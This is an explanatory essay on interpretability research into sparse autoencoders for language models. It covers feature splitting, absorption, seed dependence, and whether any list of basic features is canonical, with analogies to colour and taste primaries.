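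In tests with labelled sentences, Mueller and colleagues found that pairs helped when concepts were correlated. The shift autoencoder, which uses pairs, recovered the concepts about equally well however strong the correlation was, but probes trained on labels were more accurate up to a correlation of 0.9.

Labels are weak in a different way, because they favour whichever concepts the researchers name. In the normally distributed example, a probe trained on labels for ceremony would be just as accurate as one trained on labels for politeness, so success with either would not show that the concept was basic. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed when partial labels, matched pairs and ranked pairs guarantee that a method will separate the factors behind the data, and found that some kinds of help give no such guarantee.

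Interventions can help researchers choose between the two pairs of features only if the model treats the features differently. Suppose a model passes politeness and formality to its output unchanged. Adding one unit of ceremony to the activation then adds one unit of ceremony to the output and doesn't change coldness, so both pairs look separate. Suppose a second model doubles politeness but leaves formality unchanged. Adding one unit of ceremony then raises the output's ceremony by 1.5 and lowers its coldness by 0.5, while politeness and formality can still change independently. Only the second model gives researchers a reason to prefer politeness and formality.

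### Splitting and absorption

As a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows, one item often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with one item for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Such a split does little harm if researchers find both items.

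Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". An autoencoder could represent "short" with two active items, one for the word and one for the letter. But it can get an equally good reconstruction and a shorter description by adding the letter's direction to the item for the word and keeping the "starts with S" item inactive.

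Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. One occurred in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features were independent, a four-item autoencoder recovered all of them. When they made the second feature occur only with the first, the first item stopped responding whenever the second feature was present, and the second item's direction became a mixture of the two features' directions. They also proved that absorption reduces the quantity that training minimises.

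They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One item responded to most tokens that start with "s" but not to "short". The item for "short" overlapped only slightly with a probe's direction for "starts with S", with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main item's. But it was about five times as active as the main item, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Removing the "short" item had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first took the "starts with S" part out of that item's direction, removing the item no longer had a significant effect.

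Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. It could also mislead a monitor. An item that seems to detect deception might fail to activate on one particular kind because a narrower item had absorbed it.

### The case against a canonical list

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and irreducible. They tested completeness and irreducibility with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items for one layer of GPT-2.

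Researchers tested completeness by adding items from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Adding an item usually improved the reconstruction if its direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every item in the smaller dictionary. When it did, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. The 1,536-item dictionary had 657 items with no close counterpart in the 768-item dictionary, including one that responded to "make sure".

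To test whether the items could be broken down further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 items. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four directions from a new dictionary of 2,304. The item for Albert Einstein became a combination of items for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When given descriptions of an item's parts, a language model picked the right item from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

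Leask and colleagues attribute such combinations to the pressure for sparsity. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six items, but a blue square then activates two of them. If the dictionary has nine items, one for each combination, the blue square activates only one. A larger dictionary can therefore contain more mixtures as well as more detail.

The evidence that these lists are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that their items can be broken down into simpler ones. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Being able to write "Einstein" as a sum also doesn't show that the model builds it from those parts.

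Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that set an autoencoder's starting weights. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. In Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 shared 42%, and with nine seeds, about 35% of features still appeared in only one dictionary. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so a clear interpretation is not good evidence that a feature belongs on a unique list.

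### The case for recurring features

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found more agreement in *Position*. By choosing the autoencoder's design carefully, they reached an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features from separate runs. They argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Unstable features were active less often (0.18% of the time, against 0.44% for stable ones) and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers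 removed four times as many unstable ones.

The directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but not randomly, because together the features occupied much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often produce different sets of axes for the same region. The same ambiguity arises when choosing whether to use politeness and formality or ceremony and coldness as the axes.

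Peng and colleagues offer the strongest case for a single list of basic features. They argue that a small dictionary should recover the most common features, and that larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones. Features lost to splitting should also return once the dictionary is large enough. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers.

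About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-item dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The directions found by principal component analysis on the same collections overlapped by at most 15%. Features lost to splitting sometimes returned. The table shows how often the item for "starts with A" responded to words with three different beginnings.

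| Items in dictionary | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active items per text as the largest one. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active items. Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing the size or sparsity of a dictionary was not enough to prevent absorption, but they studied the layers of language models that generate text. Nobody knows yet whether the results for embedding models also hold for those models.

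The theory also has gaps when one feature implies another. Let a be the direction for "pet" and b the direction for "cat". A text about a cat has the activation a + b, which equals 2a + (b − a). Both descriptions use two directions, and these are active in the same texts either way. A researcher can therefore find out when "cat" is present but not whether its direction is b or b − a. Steering along b − a would make the text less about pets.

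Most of these studies treat two directions as the same feature if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46°. The cosine between politeness and ceremony is 0.707, so they would count as a match. Two unrelated directions would almost never come this close by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. The matches are therefore evidence that dictionaries find related features, but they can't show that two dictionaries have chosen the same axes.

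As of late 2026, there is good evidence that many common features recur across dictionaries, but much less evidence that rare ones do. No method gives a fixed total, because larger dictionaries keep adding features. So far, any count of a model's basic features therefore depends on the method used.

### What colour and taste had that activations lack

People with ordinary colour vision can match colours by mixing three lights, called primaries. Many sets of three will work, as long as no two of the lights can match the third. (For some colours, the experimenter has to add one of the three lights to the colour being matched.) Simple arithmetic converts the amounts for one set into the amounts for another. Matching experiments therefore show that colour vision has three dimensions, but not which three primaries are basic. That is why *Criteria for basic tastes and other sensory primaries* treats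 the tuning of receptors as a separate criterion from mixing.

Researchers know how many dimensions a language model's activations have, but this doesn't fix even the number of features, because superposition lets the model store more features than dimensions.

Taste researchers overcame a similar difficulty by finding receptors. The number of groups they found among taste neurons had depended on the substances they tested, but T1R1 is the same protein regardless. The receptors did not settle the list of basic tastes by themselves, but they were evidence from outside the responses that researchers were trying to classify. A dictionary trained on a model's activations has no such outside evidence to support it.

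### Training history, weights and other models

A model's training history could provide some outside evidence about which features are basic. Suppose a model learns to represent politeness early in training and formality later. Probes for politeness and formality would each improve in one step, while probes for ceremony and coldness would improve in two, because each depends on both features. That would favour politeness and formality as the basic pair. Wang and colleagues tracked probes for 12 concepts through training, and researchers could extend their method to mixtures of concepts. The method would not help with two features that the model learned at the same time.

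The weights are closer to receptors, because they do the computing. If a unit in a later layer reads politeness alone, its weights point along the politeness direction, but there may be no single unit that reads ceremony. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into simple pieces that each read one direction and write another. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. The model's output also has to stay the same when the researchers remove any combination of the unneeded pieces, even one chosen to do the most damage.

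Bushnaq and colleagues report less feature splitting than with activation-based methods. But the same weights can also be decomposed in many ways, as Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They narrow the choice in Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model, by tying each piece to features found in the activations. This makes the method practical, but the weights then no longer provide independent evidence about those features. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation in another way, by decomposing only the parts of the weights that process a chosen kind of text.

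Researchers can also check whether separately trained models have the same features. Peng and colleagues compared their two embedding models, counting two features as a match if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.7. They matched about 11,000 features, or 8% of each model's largest dictionary. With a threshold of 0.5, they matched about 27,000, or 21%. The shared features included ones for trade tariffs and comments in computer code.

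*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports closer agreement. The researchers trained one dictionary on activations from four language models, without labels showing which model each activation came from. When two models processed the same text, about 24 of the 32 most active dictionary items were the same. The figure was similar for a fifth model that wasn't used to train the dictionary. But adapters had first translated every model's activations into a shared space, which may have produced some of the agreement.

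The same features may also appear in different models because the models learned from similar text, or because the same method made the same mistake in each. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes representations that are consistent from those that are consistently correct. If autoencoders for ten models all absorbed "starts with S" into "short", all ten would have a "starts with S" feature that misses the word "short". Agreement would be better evidence if it came from methods with different weaknesses, for example if directions found with an autoencoder matched independently found directions that parts of the weights read.
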